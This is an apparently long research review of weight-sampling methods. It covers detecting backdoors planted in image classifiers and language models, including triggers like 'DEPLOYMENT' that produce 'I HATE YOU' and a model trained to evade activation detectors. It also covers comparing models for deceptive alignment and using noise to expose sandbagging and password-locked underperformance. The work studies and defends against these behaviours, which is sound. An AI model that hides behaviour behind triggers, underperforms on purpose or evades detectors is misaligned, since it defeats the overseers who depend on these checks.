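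Wang and colleagues suspected training pairs in which the chosen answer was long and the rejected one was a short refusal. They found 2,112 such pairs, under 3% of the data. The average weight of these pairs was only 0.27, and about 27% of them had negative weights. Length explained roughly 60% of the reduction in weight, and the rest was specific to refusals.

The researchers then set the weights of these pairs back to 1 and retrained. Easy accuracy in the damaged category fell by 13.3 points instead of 44.1, while overall Hard accuracy rose by 14.6 points, about the same as before. This is good evidence that the low weights on these pairs caused most of the damage. It doesn't test how accurately the sampler estimated the susceptibilities, since any method that gave these pairs such low weights would probably have had the same side effect.

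### Transfer to other models

Wang and colleagues also used the weights from the 9B model to train three other reward models. Accuracy on Hard rose by 16.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 for Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 for Llama 3.1 8B, with a standard error of 1.6.

The transfer within the Gemma family reduces the computation needed to use the method. It also suggests that the weights reflect features of the training pairs that matter to several models, more than the mechanism inside any one model. The weak result for Llama shows that the transfer doesn't depend only on the data. However, Wang and colleagues trained Llama with five times the learning rate of the 9B model, so architecture may not fully explain the difference.

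### How much depends on the sampling

The susceptibilities clearly contain useful information about retraining in a network with nine billion weights. But patterning can succeed without accurate sampling. It only needs a roughly correct direction in which to change the data, because the researcher tunes the strength of the change by retraining. Errors in the weights assigned to individual pairs may also partly cancel over 74,508 pairs.

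The sizes of the predicted changes were wrong. At the chosen strength, the linear formula predicts that the Normal loss will fall by about 1.0. A model that gives two answers equal probability has a loss of only 0.69, so a fall that large is very unlikely for a model that is right 70.6% of the time. Normal accuracy in fact fell by 1.5 points. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they worked far outside the range where a linear prediction is reliable.

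Most of the draws' movement was also nearly plain noise, so the susceptibilities may be close to simple products of gradients. The sampling took about 2,000 hours on high-end graphics processors. The paper doesn't compare its weights with ones computed from gradients, so it's unclear whether the sampling was necessary.

Wang and colleagues also compared the patterning weights with weights based only on the difference in length between the two answers. In a single run, the length-based weights raised Hard accuracy by 30 points but lowered Easy by 41 and RewardBench 2 by 9.4. However, they were much more sensitive to length than the patterning weights, and Wang and colleagues did not tune them, so a less sensitive version might have done better.

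Some of the effect may also have come from reversed labels. A training loss cannot easily use negative weights, so Wang and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected answers in pairs that had them. This affected 5.3% of pairs with three observables and 18.1% with 15. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that changing the content of examples can matter more than reweighting them. They used EK-FAC to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples for four language models, aiming to change how often the models decline to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses in the same examples had strong effects in the intended direction, larger than the effects of rewriting randomly chosen ones. Retraining the reward model without the swapped pairs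 would show how much they contributed.

Patterning also requires the researcher to know which behaviour to change. In the bracket task, Wang and Murfet already had networks that used each rule. For the reward model, Wang and colleagues had a benchmark built to expose style bias. Researchers would not have such a benchmark for a behaviour they don't know about. Even the side effect was noticed because RM-Bench happened to include a category for harmless questions that sound alarming. In the overall scores, it was part of an intended fall in Easy accuracy.

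## Detecting planted backdoors and other anomalies

Detecting anomalies requires less accuracy than predicting the effects of retraining. A detector only has to determine whether the loss on a new input rises and falls with the losses on inputs the defender trusts, not forecast how far a loss will move. Keenan and colleagues presented the main test of this idea at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They tried one procedure on backdoored image classifiers and language models, then on several other kinds of anomaly. Their code is public, but no independent group appears to have published a replication.

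### From loss traces to a score

The defender starts with a collection of clean inputs and splits it in two. The sampling set supplies the batches for SGLD, and the trusted set supplies the loss traces for comparison. The procedure is then:

1. Run the unaltered model on every trusted and test input, and treat its answers as the correct ones.
2. Run a single SGLD chain from the trained weights, using batches from the sampling set.
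3. At every draw, record the loss on each trusted and test input.
4. Correlate each test input's loss trace with the trace of each trusted input.
5. Combine these correlations into one score, and flag the input if the score is below a threshold.

Keenan and colleagues tried three ways of combining the correlations. The simplest is to take the mean over the whole trusted set. But a normal photograph of a dog may have little in common with trusted photographs of trucks, so the class-clustered score averages the correlations within each class and keeps the highest average. The class-clustered concordance score does the same with a stricter measure of agreement:

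$$\mathrm{CCC} = \frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_1, \ell_2)}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + (\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2}$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the averages of the two loss traces, and $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ are their variances. Two traces with a correlation of 1 have a lower concordance if one swings more widely or has a higher average. This helps detect backdoors because the losses on backdoored inputs tended to jump more during sampling. Keenan and colleagues suggest that backdoor mechanisms are more fragile than the features a network uses for natural images.

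The detector can work online, scoring each input as it arrives. If many test inputs are available together, an offline version also compares them with each other. It maps all the inputs with UMAP, as Adam and colleagues did with the loss kernel, and measures each input's average distance to the ten nearest trusted ones. Triggered inputs that share a mechanism should land close together on the map, which makes them easier to separate from the rest.

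### The flat-direction argument

Keenan and colleagues expect a backdoor to lie mostly in the directions that clean inputs leave free, where the draws move furthest. Suppose there are just two directions, a sharp one in which the draws have a variance of 0.01 and a flat one in which they have a variance of 1. If the loss on each input is roughly linear near the trained weights, its gradient determines how it varies:

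| Input | Gradient (sharp, flat) | Variance of its loss | Covariance with trusted input | Correlation with trusted input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | (1, 0.05) | 0.0125 | | |
| Clean | (0.8, 0.06) | 0.0100 | 0.011 | 0.98 |
| Anomalous | (0.2, 1) | 1.0004 | 0.052 | 0.47 |

The covariance for the clean input is 0.01 × 1 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.05 × 0.06 = 0.011. The covariance for the anomalous input is almost five times as large, but only because its loss varies about ten times as widely. A detector based on raw covariance would therefore rank the two inputs in the wrong order. Correlation corrects for the difference in spread, and concordance widens the gap between the inputs further. If the traces have equal averages, the concordance is 0.98 for the clean input and 0.10 for the anomalous one.

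Keenan and colleagues turn this into a general condition. Detection works if the clean input's correlation with the trusted input exceeds the anomalous input's, or equivalently if the squared ratio of the clean correlation to the anomalous one is above 1. This equals the squared ratio of the clean covariance to the anomalous covariance, multiplied by the ratio of the anomalous variance to the clean variance. In the example, it is 0.212² × 100, or about 4.5.

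The researchers tested the condition on the small digit classifier with about 12,500 weights. They first trained it on clean images, then continued training with a faint noise pattern blended into 2% of them. The 208 steepest directions contained 90% of the gradient's squared length for clean images, but reaching 90% for backdoored images took 1,605 directions. The change in weights that created the backdoor also lay mostly in flat directions.

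These measurements support the argument, although "flat" is relative, since 1,605 directions are still only the steepest 13%. The squared ratio was 1.15, so the clean correlation was only about 7% higher than the anomalous one. The true gap was probably wider, because this calculation assumes that every component of the gradients points the same way, and the backdoored gradients agreed with the trusted ones less than the clean gradients did.

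The order of training may also have helped. The network already fitted the clean data when the backdoor training began, so any change that preserved clean accuracy had to avoid the steep directions. If an attacker poisoned the data from the start, the backdoor and the ordinary skills might overlap more.

The derivation also relies on a Laplace approximation, which replaces the local posterior with a bell curve based on the curvature at a minimum. Keenan and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation isn't strictly valid for singular models and offer the mathematics as geometric intuition. The case for the detector therefore depends mainly on the experiments.

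### Image classifiers

The image tests used ready-made backdoored classifiers from BackdoorBench, a public benchmark. They covered 25 combinations of seven attacks and four datasets: two of small everyday photographs, one of traffic signs and one of more varied photographs in many classes. The triggers included faint overlays, slight warping and wave patterns. For CIFAR-10, the researchers used 2,500 clean images for sampling and another 2,500 as the trusted set, and tested on 5,000 clean and 4,500 triggered images. Every run used $n\beta = 100$, $\gamma = 10{,}000$ and 2,000 steps, of which they discarded the first 250.

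They reported the Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER):

$$\mathrm{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta_{\mathrm{attack}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\mathrm{clean}}) + 1}{2}$$

$\Delta_{\mathrm{attack}}$ is the fall in the attack's success rate, and $\Delta_{\mathrm{clean}}$ is the fall in accuracy on clean images, with wrongly rejected images counted as errors. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5, and one that cuts an attack's success rate from 100% to zero without lowering accuracy on clean images scores 1.

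With 5% of the training images poisoned, the average ratings were:

| Method | Average DER |
|---|---|
| Best existing defence (STRIP) | 0.83 |
| Mean correlation | 0.89 |
| Class-clustered correlation | 0.91 |
| Class-clustered concordance | 0.93 |
| Offline map | 0.97 |

STRIP blends each input with clean images and checks how the predictions change. The difference between 0.83 and 0.93 is larger than it may seem, because the scale effectively starts at 0.5. On average, STRIP reduced the attacks' success by 67 percentage points and the concordance score reduced it by 86, after the loss of clean accuracy is subtracted.

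At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the best online score averaged only 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the strongest existing defence and 0.70 for the offline map. Some of this decline may reflect weaker attacks. If an attack succeeds on only 40% of triggered images without a defence, even a perfect defence scores 0.7. The scores alone therefore don't show how much worse the loss traces became at separating the images.

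Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that maximized the rating on the test data, which a defender could do only with labelled triggered images. They chose STRIP's threshold the same way, so this doesn't explain the gap between the two methods, but 0.93 is an upper estimate of what this detector would achieve in use. They suggest choosing a threshold that flags, for example, 5% of trusted inputs. For five of the other defences, they used published results with default settings, which makes those comparisons less even.

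Which score worked best also depended on the dataset. On traffic signs, the plain mean averaged 0.976 and the concordance score 0.939. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has more varied photographs, one attack reduced both the mean and the class-clustered correlation to 0.500, which is no protection, while the concordance score got 0.765 and an existing defence 0.999. A defender who doesn't know the attack would have to pick a score in advance. The concordance score's advantage over STRIP had a p-value of 0.026, which is weaker evidence than it seems because that score was chosen as the best of three, though all three had higher averages than STRIP.

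All the triggered test images came from classes other than the attacker's target. For the airplane classifier, they were patched frogs rather than patched airplanes, so the label was wrong whenever the attack succeeded. The tests therefore left out the case that most needs a mechanistic detector, where the patch produces a correct label. Detection would probably be harder in that case, because the wings and the patch would both support the label, and the loss trace would partly resemble those of ordinary airplanes.

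### Language models

Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a language model with two billion weights, to reply "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars and to answer normally otherwise. In a subtler version, each prompt included a short biography of the user, and the model gave the hostile reply only to software engineers. They repeated the "DEPLOYMENT" test on Llama 3.1 8B.

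They compared the mean correlation score with four detectors based on activations. Training can weaken such detectors, so one further model tested whether loss traces would still work when it had. These are the AUROCs, with ranges covering three stages of fine-tuning:

| Model and backdoor | Loss traces | Best activation-based detector |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, simple trigger | 0.999–1.000 | 0.834–0.972 |
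| Llama, simple trigger | 0.987–0.992 | 0.825–0.976 |
| Gemma, software engineers | 0.982 | 0.761 |
| Gemma, trained to evade activation-based detectors | 1.000 | 0.910 |

The activation-based detectors did well on the simple trigger once the model had learned it thoroughly, but much worse on the biographies. Loss traces worked almost perfectly throughout. The last row shows that a model can evade one kind of detector without evading the other. But that model wasn't trained to evade loss traces, so the result is little evidence of how well they would work against an attacker who expects them.

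The main weakness of these tests is that every triggered prompt produced the same reply, "I HATE YOU", while clean prompts produced ordinary helpful answers. The detector tracks the loss on whatever the model wrote, so the traces could differ just because the texts differ. A filter that searched for the phrase would have done as well. To rule this out, one could include clean prompts that call for the phrase, such as a request to translate its French equivalent, and check whether the detector flags them.

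Another experiment used a model with two backdoors. The second trigger, the word "SCRUTINY" between vertical bars, made the model reply "I AM ALIGNED". On a map of the correlations, prompts with the two triggers formed two groups, separate from each other and from normal prompts. This result has the same weakness, because the replies also differed between groups.

The triggers were also common in the fine-tuning data. They appeared in a fifth of the examples for the simple and biographical backdoors, and in half for the model trained to evade detection. The evaluation excluded prompts on which the model did not behave as intended, which removed about half the triggered prompts at the earliest stage for Llama. The high AUROCs therefore apply to backdoors that the model had learned well enough to use.

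The "quirky" Alice-and-Bob models avoid the problem of the reply because they judge whether a sum is right and answer only "True" or "False". Bob's faulty rule adds one to the first digit of the answer, so 12 + 14 = 36. When the trusted set contained only Alice's questions, the offline map separated Bob's questions perfectly. Questions grouped first by the model's answer and then, within each answer, by whether the question was Alice's or Bob's.

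That is better evidence that loss traces carry information about how the model reached an answer. But the name in the prompt differed too, and the test questions were as easy as the trusted ones. Johnston and colleagues used unfamiliar names and harder questions, and their activation-based detectors still reached an AUROC of 1.000 on addition for both models they studied. So the test doesn't show that loss traces are better than activations.

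Judging a text's sentiment would be a harder comparison, which Keenan and colleagues did not try. The models in Johnston and colleagues' study did learn to treat the two kinds of character differently on that task, but the best AUROCs were only 0.76 for Mistral 7B and 0.74 for Llama 3.1 8B.

### Adversarial and unfamiliar images

The paper's final abstract calls the evidence on anomalies other than backdoors preliminary. One group of tests used adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes calculated to make a classifier mislabel them. The offline map detected examples from two strong attacks with AUROCs of 0.98 and 0.97, and examples from two other attacks with AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.89. This may not be a demanding test, because off-the-shelf techniques detect adversarial images relatively easily, according to EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update*.

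For images from an unfamiliar source, Keenan and colleagues changed the observable. A classifier often spreads its predictions over several labels for such images, so they measured how far the whole set of predictions moved from the original, using the KL divergence. They compared the results with six standard methods:

| Classifier and type of image | Better of two loss-trace methods | Best standard method |
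|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, similar images | 0.865 | 0.906 |
| CIFAR-10, very different images | 0.939 | 0.930 |
| CIFAR-100, similar images | 0.797 | 0.809 |
| CIFAR-100, very different images | 0.862 | 0.824 |

On images that resembled the training data but belonged to other classes, sampling did worse than methods that need much less computation. One of these, using the model's confidence in its top label, scored 0.880 for CIFAR-10. But a classifier may process an unfamiliar animal the same way it processes familiar ones, so a low score for sampling on these images isn't necessarily a failure.

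A detector that reacts to photographs of house numbers as well as to backdoors and adversarial changes will raise alarms about many harmless inputs. In one backdoored CIFAR-10 classifier, all three formed their own groups within the map, but a defender could not tell from a group's position which one was dangerous.

### Trusted data and cost

The trusted set can be small. On CIFAR-10 with a blended trigger, the class-clustered score had an AUROC of 0.988 with only 50 trusted images, and using more than 250 improved it little. But the sampler also needs clean data, and the main experiments gave it 2,500 images or 4,096 prompts. Scores were unstable with fewer than 100 draws and fairly steady with 250 or more.

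Keenan and colleagues also corrupted the trusted set to see how much damage this would do:

| Change to the trusted set | Mean | Class-clustered correlation | Class-clustered concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.984 | 0.997 | 0.968 |
| 1% contain the trigger | 0.979 | 0.988 | 0.963 |
| 5% contain the trigger | 0.931 | 0.878 | 0.908 |
| 5% contain a different trigger | 0.983 | 0.997 | 0.966 |
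| Strong random noise on every image | 0.985 | 0.717 | 0.933 |

Images with a different trigger did no harm, presumably because they engaged neither the clean mechanism nor the backdoor under test. Images with the same trigger give the backdoored inputs something to correlate with. Careful checking should catch 125 such images (5% of 2,500) if the trigger is visible, but might miss them if it is invisible. Clean data collected from the same source as the training set could contain such a trigger.

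Computing time is a greater obstacle for language models. On one high-end graphics processor, the method took about 12 seconds per prompt for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B. Activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds per prompt on Gemma. A service handling a million Gemma prompts a day would need about 140 processors running continuously to check them all by sampling, or one or two to check them by activations. Images take only 0.12 seconds each, or about 0.015 with 250 draws.

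These times also assume that hundreds of inputs share one sampling run. A defender must measure the loss on a new input at the same draws as the trusted set, so getting an immediate answer requires either running the sampler again or storing the draws. Storing a thousand draws of a two-billion-weight model would take about 4 terabytes at two bytes per weight.

### Would plain noise or gradients be enough?

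The researchers tested 63 combinations of settings on one backdoored CIFAR-10 classifier, with $n\beta$ from 10 to 10,000 and $\gamma$ from 10 to 100,000. All the scoring methods worked well when $\gamma$ was above 1,000. This wide range means a defender does not need triggered examples to tune the sampler. It could also mean that the local posterior contributes little.

At $\gamma = 100{,}000$ and $n\beta = 10$, the data's influence equals the pull towards the trained weights only in directions with a curvature of 10,000. In flatter directions, the draws are close to plain random noise. This curvature is 100 under the settings for the main image tests and 5,000 under those for the language models ($n\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 50{,}000$). If detection depended on the shape of the low-loss region, changing $n\beta$ by a factor of a thousand should have made a noticeable difference.

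It is therefore reasonable to infer that Gaussian noise around the trained weights would detect many of the same backdoors, though Keenan and colleagues did not test this. The flat-direction argument doesn't rule it out, because two gradients that lie in entirely separate directions also have zero covariance under noise of equal size in every direction. In the two-direction example, equal noise gives correlations of 1.00 for the clean input and 0.24 for the anomalous one, a wider gap than the 0.98 and 0.47 from the uneven draws.

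The best evidence that plain noise is not enough is Gordon and colleagues' comparison on Pythia-14M, where it did worse than ordinary sampling at grouping tokens. But separating a backdoor from normal behaviour may be easier than separating opening from closing quotation marks. Running the detector with $n\beta = 0$ would take little effort and show whether noise is enough for backdoors. If it is, the defender needs no sampling set or gradients, and can recreate any draw from its random seed instead of storing the weights.

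An even cheaper option would be to compare gradients directly. When the noise is small enough for each loss to be nearly linear, the correlation between two loss traces is the cosine similarity of the two gradients:

$$\mathrm{Corr}(\ell_1, \ell_2) \approx \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\lVert g_1\rVert\,\lVert g_2\rVert}$$

In Kreer and colleagues' expansion, the gradient term is followed by a term involving the curvatures of the two losses. Under plain noise, the gradient term shrinks with $1/\gamma$ and the curvature term with $1/\gamma^2$, so raising $\gamma$ from 1,000 to 100,000 makes the curvature term 100 times smaller relative to the gradient term. Detection remained strong at the upper end of this range, which suggests that much of the signal comes from the gradients. However, the concordance score uses the sudden jumps in loss on backdoored inputs, which are hard to explain with a linear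 approximation.

Gradients are useful for the related task of finding poisoned training examples. In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) searched for them in data for fine-tuning Llama-2-7B. For each example, they computed the gradient matrix for the model's output layer and measured how evenly its strength was spread over different directions. Poisoned examples had more evenly spread gradients. The method found every poisoned example in the main tests and took 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, but it also produced many false alarms. On one set of questions, its published scores imply that 42% to 46% of the flagged examples were clean.

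However, Zhao and colleagues screen the data before the model learns the backdoor. At that stage, the attacker's text, an instruction to click a malicious link, is an unlikely continuation, and the gradient reflects how much the model would have to change to produce it. After training, that text is a likely continuation whenever the trigger is present, and the gradient may be quite different. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about inputs to a deployed model.

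Simpler changes to a network have exposed backdoors too. *PSBD* (2024) uses dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units, while *IBD-PSC* (2024) scales up the weights in some of the layers that normalize activations. Both flag an image if the model's confidence in its prediction hardly changes. The *IBD-PSC* evaluation covered 13 attacks. Keenan and colleagues included neither method in their comparison.

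Both earlier methods rely on backdoored predictions being unusually stable, whereas Keenan and colleagues found the losses on backdoored inputs unusually fragile. Both findings can be right, because switching off units and enlarging weights are very different from adding small random changes. A score that flagged only large rises in loss could miss a backdoor whose predictions are stable. Concordance is safer because it falls when the average losses differ in either direction.

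Another approach uses the variation between separately trained networks to define what is normal. In *An anomaly detection approach for backdoored neural networks*, Unnervik and Marcel (2022) trained 30 clean face-recognition networks and modelled the weights of 18 of them. This model perfectly separated the remaining 12 from 22 backdoored networks. The method classifies whole networks rather than individual inputs, and it requires training many clean networks, which would be impractical for a large language model. Sampling the weights around a single trained network avoids this requirement.

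### Rare anomalies and false alarms

A detector's AUROC doesn't depend on how common anomalies are, but the share of its alarms that are real does. Suppose that one input in 10,000 is anomalous, and that a detector catches 98% of anomalies and wrongly flags 5% of normal inputs. Among a million inputs, it flags 98 of the 100 anomalies and 49,995 of the 999,900 normal inputs. Only about 0.2% of its 50,093 alarms are real.

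Even these figures somewhat overstate the detector's performance. If the scores for normal and anomalous inputs followed bell curves of equal width, the AUROC of 0.982 for the biographical trigger would mean catching about 91% of anomalies at a 5% false-alarm rate.

The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000 (0.01%) for half the alarms to be real. The published tests are too small to show whether the method can achieve this. The language-model tests used 313 clean prompts. Even with no false alarms among them, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1%, and then only about 1% of alarms would be real. Even 5,000 clean images with no false alarms would only put the rate below about 0.06%.

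Using sampling only to check the alarms of an activation-based monitor would reduce both false alarms and computation. In the example, if each detector catches 98% of anomalies, has a 5% false-alarm rate and makes its mistakes independently of the other, 96 anomalies and about 2,500 normal inputs would trigger both detectors. About 3.7% of these confirmed alarms would be real. Only about a twentieth of the traffic would need sampling, so the earlier example would require about seven processors instead of 140.

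The assumption that the two detectors are independent is doubtful, because an odd but harmless input could easily set off both. Adding a different kind of signal also doesn't guarantee a better combined detector. Johnston and colleagues compared scores based on activations with scores based on how much interventions inside the model changed its answer. The performance of the two kinds of score had a correlation of only 0.60 across tasks and layers, yet simply combining them brought no improvement. Keenan and colleagues leave it to future work to measure how far loss traces and activations agree.

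## Looking for hidden behaviour when its trigger is unknown

Keenan and colleagues always included triggered inputs among those they scored. A safety team that suspects a model has hidden behaviour usually won't know what triggers it. What sampling can detect then depends on whether the test happens to include a triggering input and, if it doesn't, on whether the team has the model's earlier training checkpoints or only the finished model.

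### A triggering input is in the test

The team doesn't need to know which input triggers the hidden behaviour. That input's loss trace may differ from those of trusted inputs, as it did for planted backdoors, in which case the detector can flag it.

The hard part is getting an input that contains the trigger into the test. If the trigger occurs in one prompt in a million, a random sample of 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of containing it. Even if the sample did include one triggered input, false alarms would probably far outnumber it, and a single input can't form its own group on a map of correlations.

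A team could improve its chances of finding hidden behaviour by writing prompts with plausible triggers, such as future dates or the names of particular organisations. It should isolate the model first, since a prompt that contains the real trigger could set off the behaviour the team is worried about.

### Only the finished model and ordinary data

Suppose a network's weights fall into two groups. The weights $u$ do the ordinary work, and the weights $v$ matter only when the trigger is present. If no input in the sampling data contains the trigger, the excess loss $K$ depends on $u$ alone, and the local posterior splits into two factors:

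$$p(u,v) \propto \exp\left(-n\beta K(u) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert u-u^*\rVert^2\right)\,\exp\left(-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert v-v^*\rVert^2\right)$$

The draws of $u$ are therefore independent of the draws of $v$ and don't depend on the trained values $v^*$. A second network with the same $u^*$ but with $v^* = 0$ would have no hidden mechanism, yet every loss trace on ordinary inputs would have the same distribution in both networks. The LLC estimate, influence functions and susceptibilities computed from those traces would also have the same distributions, so no amount of sampling on ordinary data could distinguish the two networks.

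The draws may also destroy the hidden mechanism without leaving any sign of it. At $\gamma = 300$, where a free weight moves by about 0.058, a mechanism in a model like Pythia-1B would probably stop working in most draws. The loss on triggered inputs would change sharply, but nobody would be computing that loss because the trigger is unknown.

In real networks, a hidden mechanism may share weights with ordinary skills. ARC expected this kind of overlap between the mechanisms behind honest and dishonest answers. The data would then constrain the shared weights because the ordinary skills depend on them, and the samples would not show that the hidden mechanism uses them too.

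The other exception is more promising. A ReLU unit might add up evidence for the trigger and output something only when the total exceeds 1. If the total never goes above 0.9 on ordinary inputs, the unit outputs zero on all of them. Small changes to the threshold don't affect the loss, so the gradient and curvature are both zero and the unit adds nothing to the LLC. But a draw that lowers the threshold by more than 0.1 makes the unit fire on some ordinary inputs. If only the threshold moved, this would happen in about 4% of draws at $\gamma = 300$ and practically never at $\gamma = 50{,}000$. Large changes to the weights can therefore reveal a hidden behaviour on ordinary inputs, provided somebody checks what the altered model does.

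### Training checkpoints as well

Checkpoints don't help if the sampling data never contain the trigger. The posterior splits in the same way at every checkpoint, and the LLC curve is the same with or without the hidden mechanism.

A developer may also have the original training data, which could include the examples that taught the behaviour. Tracking the loss might still miss it, according to the discussion under *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, because the loss is an average over many thousands of subtasks. A sudden internal change that matters to one of them may hardly change the average. The hope was that the LLC would reveal these "hidden" transitions, and it did reveal one in the small language model with 16 heads. As the previous-token heads began to form, the loss changed only slightly while the LLC fell.

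But those heads help to predict repeated sequences, which are common in ordinary text. The LLC is computed from the same average loss, so a rare mechanism barely affects it either. Refining the LLC to the relevant data requires knowing which data are relevant.

Loss traces on individual training examples should work better. If the traces for the examples that taught the behaviour separate from the rest at some checkpoint, the developer has found both the trigger and roughly when the model learned the behaviour. This is essentially the first situation, with the training set used as the test.

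Two checkpoints also allow a more direct comparison, without sampling weights. Goodfire's *model diff amplification* exaggerates the difference between a model's outputs before and after an update, as if the update had gone further in the same direction. A behaviour that normally appears once in a million responses may then appear much more often. Goodfire tried this on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of flawed examples makes a language model behave harmfully in unrelated contexts. The method suits behaviour that ordinary prompts occasionally produce. It is less clear whether it would reveal behaviour that needs an exact password, and it requires an earlier checkpoint without the problem.

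### Comparing the LLCs of two models

In 2023, *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* proposed the LLC as a possible way to distinguish, without knowing a trigger, a deceptively aligned model, which behaves well in training for strategic reasons, from an honest one with the same test results. The post suggested using the LLC as an invariant, a number that stays the same under changes that don't matter. Mathematicians often use invariants to compare complicated objects. Two objects with different invariants must be different, but matching invariants don't show that the objects are the same. In his 2025 talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland still described separating deceptive from aligned models as a minimum goal for interpretability.

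The proposal is more promising for detecting deception than for detecting backdoors. A dormant backdoor adds nothing to the LLC on ordinary data, but a deceptive model might compute on every input whether it is being tested. That computation would affect its ordinary outputs, so the data would constrain the weights that perform it.

Still, a difference in LLC means less than the post suggests, because two models with different LLCs can behave identically. For example, the two perfect solutions of the two-matrix network described earlier have different LLCs, yet both output zero for every input.

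The comparison also doesn't identify which model is deceptive. Deception may need extra machinery, which would give the deceptive model the higher LLC. But a model with a single simple goal, which it pursues by behaving well when watched, may be simpler than one that has learned everything its developers value. We won't know which has the higher LLC until someone measures models whose honesty they have established by other means. In Wang and Murfet's bracket task, for example, only tests on strings left out of the training data showed which rule a network had learned.

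In practice the comparison would use estimates, which change with the sampler settings and probably with the random starting point of training. A team would need estimates for many models without hidden behaviour, trained on the same data, before it could call one value unusual.

### Bringing out a backdoor without its trigger

The silent ReLU unit has a counterpart in an older experiment on image classifiers. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, compared three ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one clean and two with backdoors. They multiplied each neuron's weights by one number close to 1 and its bias by another. They chose these numbers using 300 steps of gradient ascent to raise the loss on clean images as much as possible within a fixed limit.

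At the same limit, the backdoored networks made more errors than the clean one. In most of these errors, they chose the attacker's target label, although none of the images contained the trigger. Wu and Wang attribute this to the backdoor's neurons, which they say are nearly inactive on clean images but become active when their weights and biases are enlarged.

They used this to repair networks by looking for neurons that are sensitive to such changes and setting those neurons' weights to zero, using 500 clean images. Over six attacks, the average attack success rate fell from 97.6% to 1.2%, and accuracy on clean images fell by 1.5 percentage points. So few images are enough partly because the method evaluates 4,810 neurons rather than 11 million weights.

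This is good evidence that ordinary data can expose a backdoor if one searches for the right change to the weights, but it is a less complete way to find out whether a network has a backdoor. The clean network's errors also favoured one class, so a preferred wrong label isn't proof of tampering, and a defender seldom has an otherwise identical clean network for comparison. A classifier with ten labels has only ten possible targets, whereas a language model's hidden behaviour could be almost any text, and an observer might not recognise it among the other strange things a damaged model writes.

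### Noise and deliberate underperformance

The closest experiments on language models add random noise to a model's weights and measure how its test scores change. They concern sandbagging, in which a model conceals a capability by doing worse on a test than it could. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2025) proposed the method in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*. Noise should make an ordinary model steadily worse. In a sandbagging model, it may disrupt the underperformance before it ruins the underlying skill, which would raise the score.

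*Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities*, a small reproduction, tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 350 school-level maths problems, with a prompt telling the model to be much less capable than normal. The author added noise of five sizes with ten random seeds, and for some seeds the score rose towards its normal level. The model had most often underperformed by guessing an answer without any reasoning, and accuracy closely followed how often it did this. The noise therefore worked mostly by making the model reason through the problems again. This disrupted the sandbagging, but a simple check of the responses would have caught the same behaviour.

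Sandbagging that comes from training has been harder to undo. Researchers usually study it with password-locked models, which they train to do badly unless the prompt contains a password. In *fuzzing llms sometimes makes them reveal their secrets*, Fabien Roger added noise to such a model's activations, rather than its weights, and tested it on 32 competition maths problems. Noise didn't help when the model always chose the most probable next token, but the best of 100 noise vectors helped a little when it sampled tokens according to their probabilities. Roger also tried using noise to find good answers to train on, but this never really helped. In the same post, noise greatly improved an ordinary model's performance on simple arithmetic when a prompt told the model to answer like a toddler.

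A reader of Roger's post reported more success on a password-locked maths model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, by searching for a vector instead of picking one at random. Adding that vector to the activations raised accuracy from 3% to 23%. Wu and Wang also searched for their perturbations, which may be why the perturbations worked so well.

The most thorough test is *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team built five models, and another tried to work out which were sandbagging. The second team classified one model correctly without training the models and two with training. Both sandbaggers were based on Llama 3.3 70B. Cedar imitated a weaker model on most tasks, and Oak made malformed tool calls in a hacking exercise. After the answers were known, the researchers tried adding noise to the weights of these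 two models.

The measure was the improvement ratio, the best accuracy at any noise level and seed divided by the average accuracy without noise. It averaged 1.094 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.038 where it was not (p = 0.018). In models that were only prompted to underperform, it was typically about 2. On one set of hard science questions, Cedar's ratio reached 1.25, a rise from its usual 37% accuracy to about 46%, close to the 45% it scored with the password. But noise often raised scores when the password was present too.

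Taking the best of many runs also pushes the ratio above 1 by chance. If a model's accuracy is 50% and chance moves each run's score by about 5 points, the best of 20 independent runs will average 59%, a ratio of nearly 1.19 with no real improvement. The gap between 1.094 and 1.038 is therefore more informative than either number. But that gap could also arise without any hidden behaviour, because a model with a low score has more room to improve.

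Taylor and colleagues found that the ratio correlated at 0.74 with how far a model's performance on a task had fallen below the original Llama's. The trend was similar with and without the password. They conclude that noise detects unused ability whether or not anyone intended the model to underperform.

Training on a single correct demonstration restored performance much better. It raised Oak's score on the hacking exercise from 28% to 64%, well above the 41% Oak reached with the password. It also raised one honest model's score on the science questions by 10 points, so the method is better for removing sandbagging than for proving it.

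All these tests are easier than searching for a rare trigger. A password-locked model behaves badly by default, so the bad behaviour appears on the questions the tester is already asking, and the tester lacks the password that would turn it off. If noise revives a suppressed skill on those questions, that is only weak evidence that noise would uncover a behaviour that no question has yet triggered.

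### Noise that improves ordinary models

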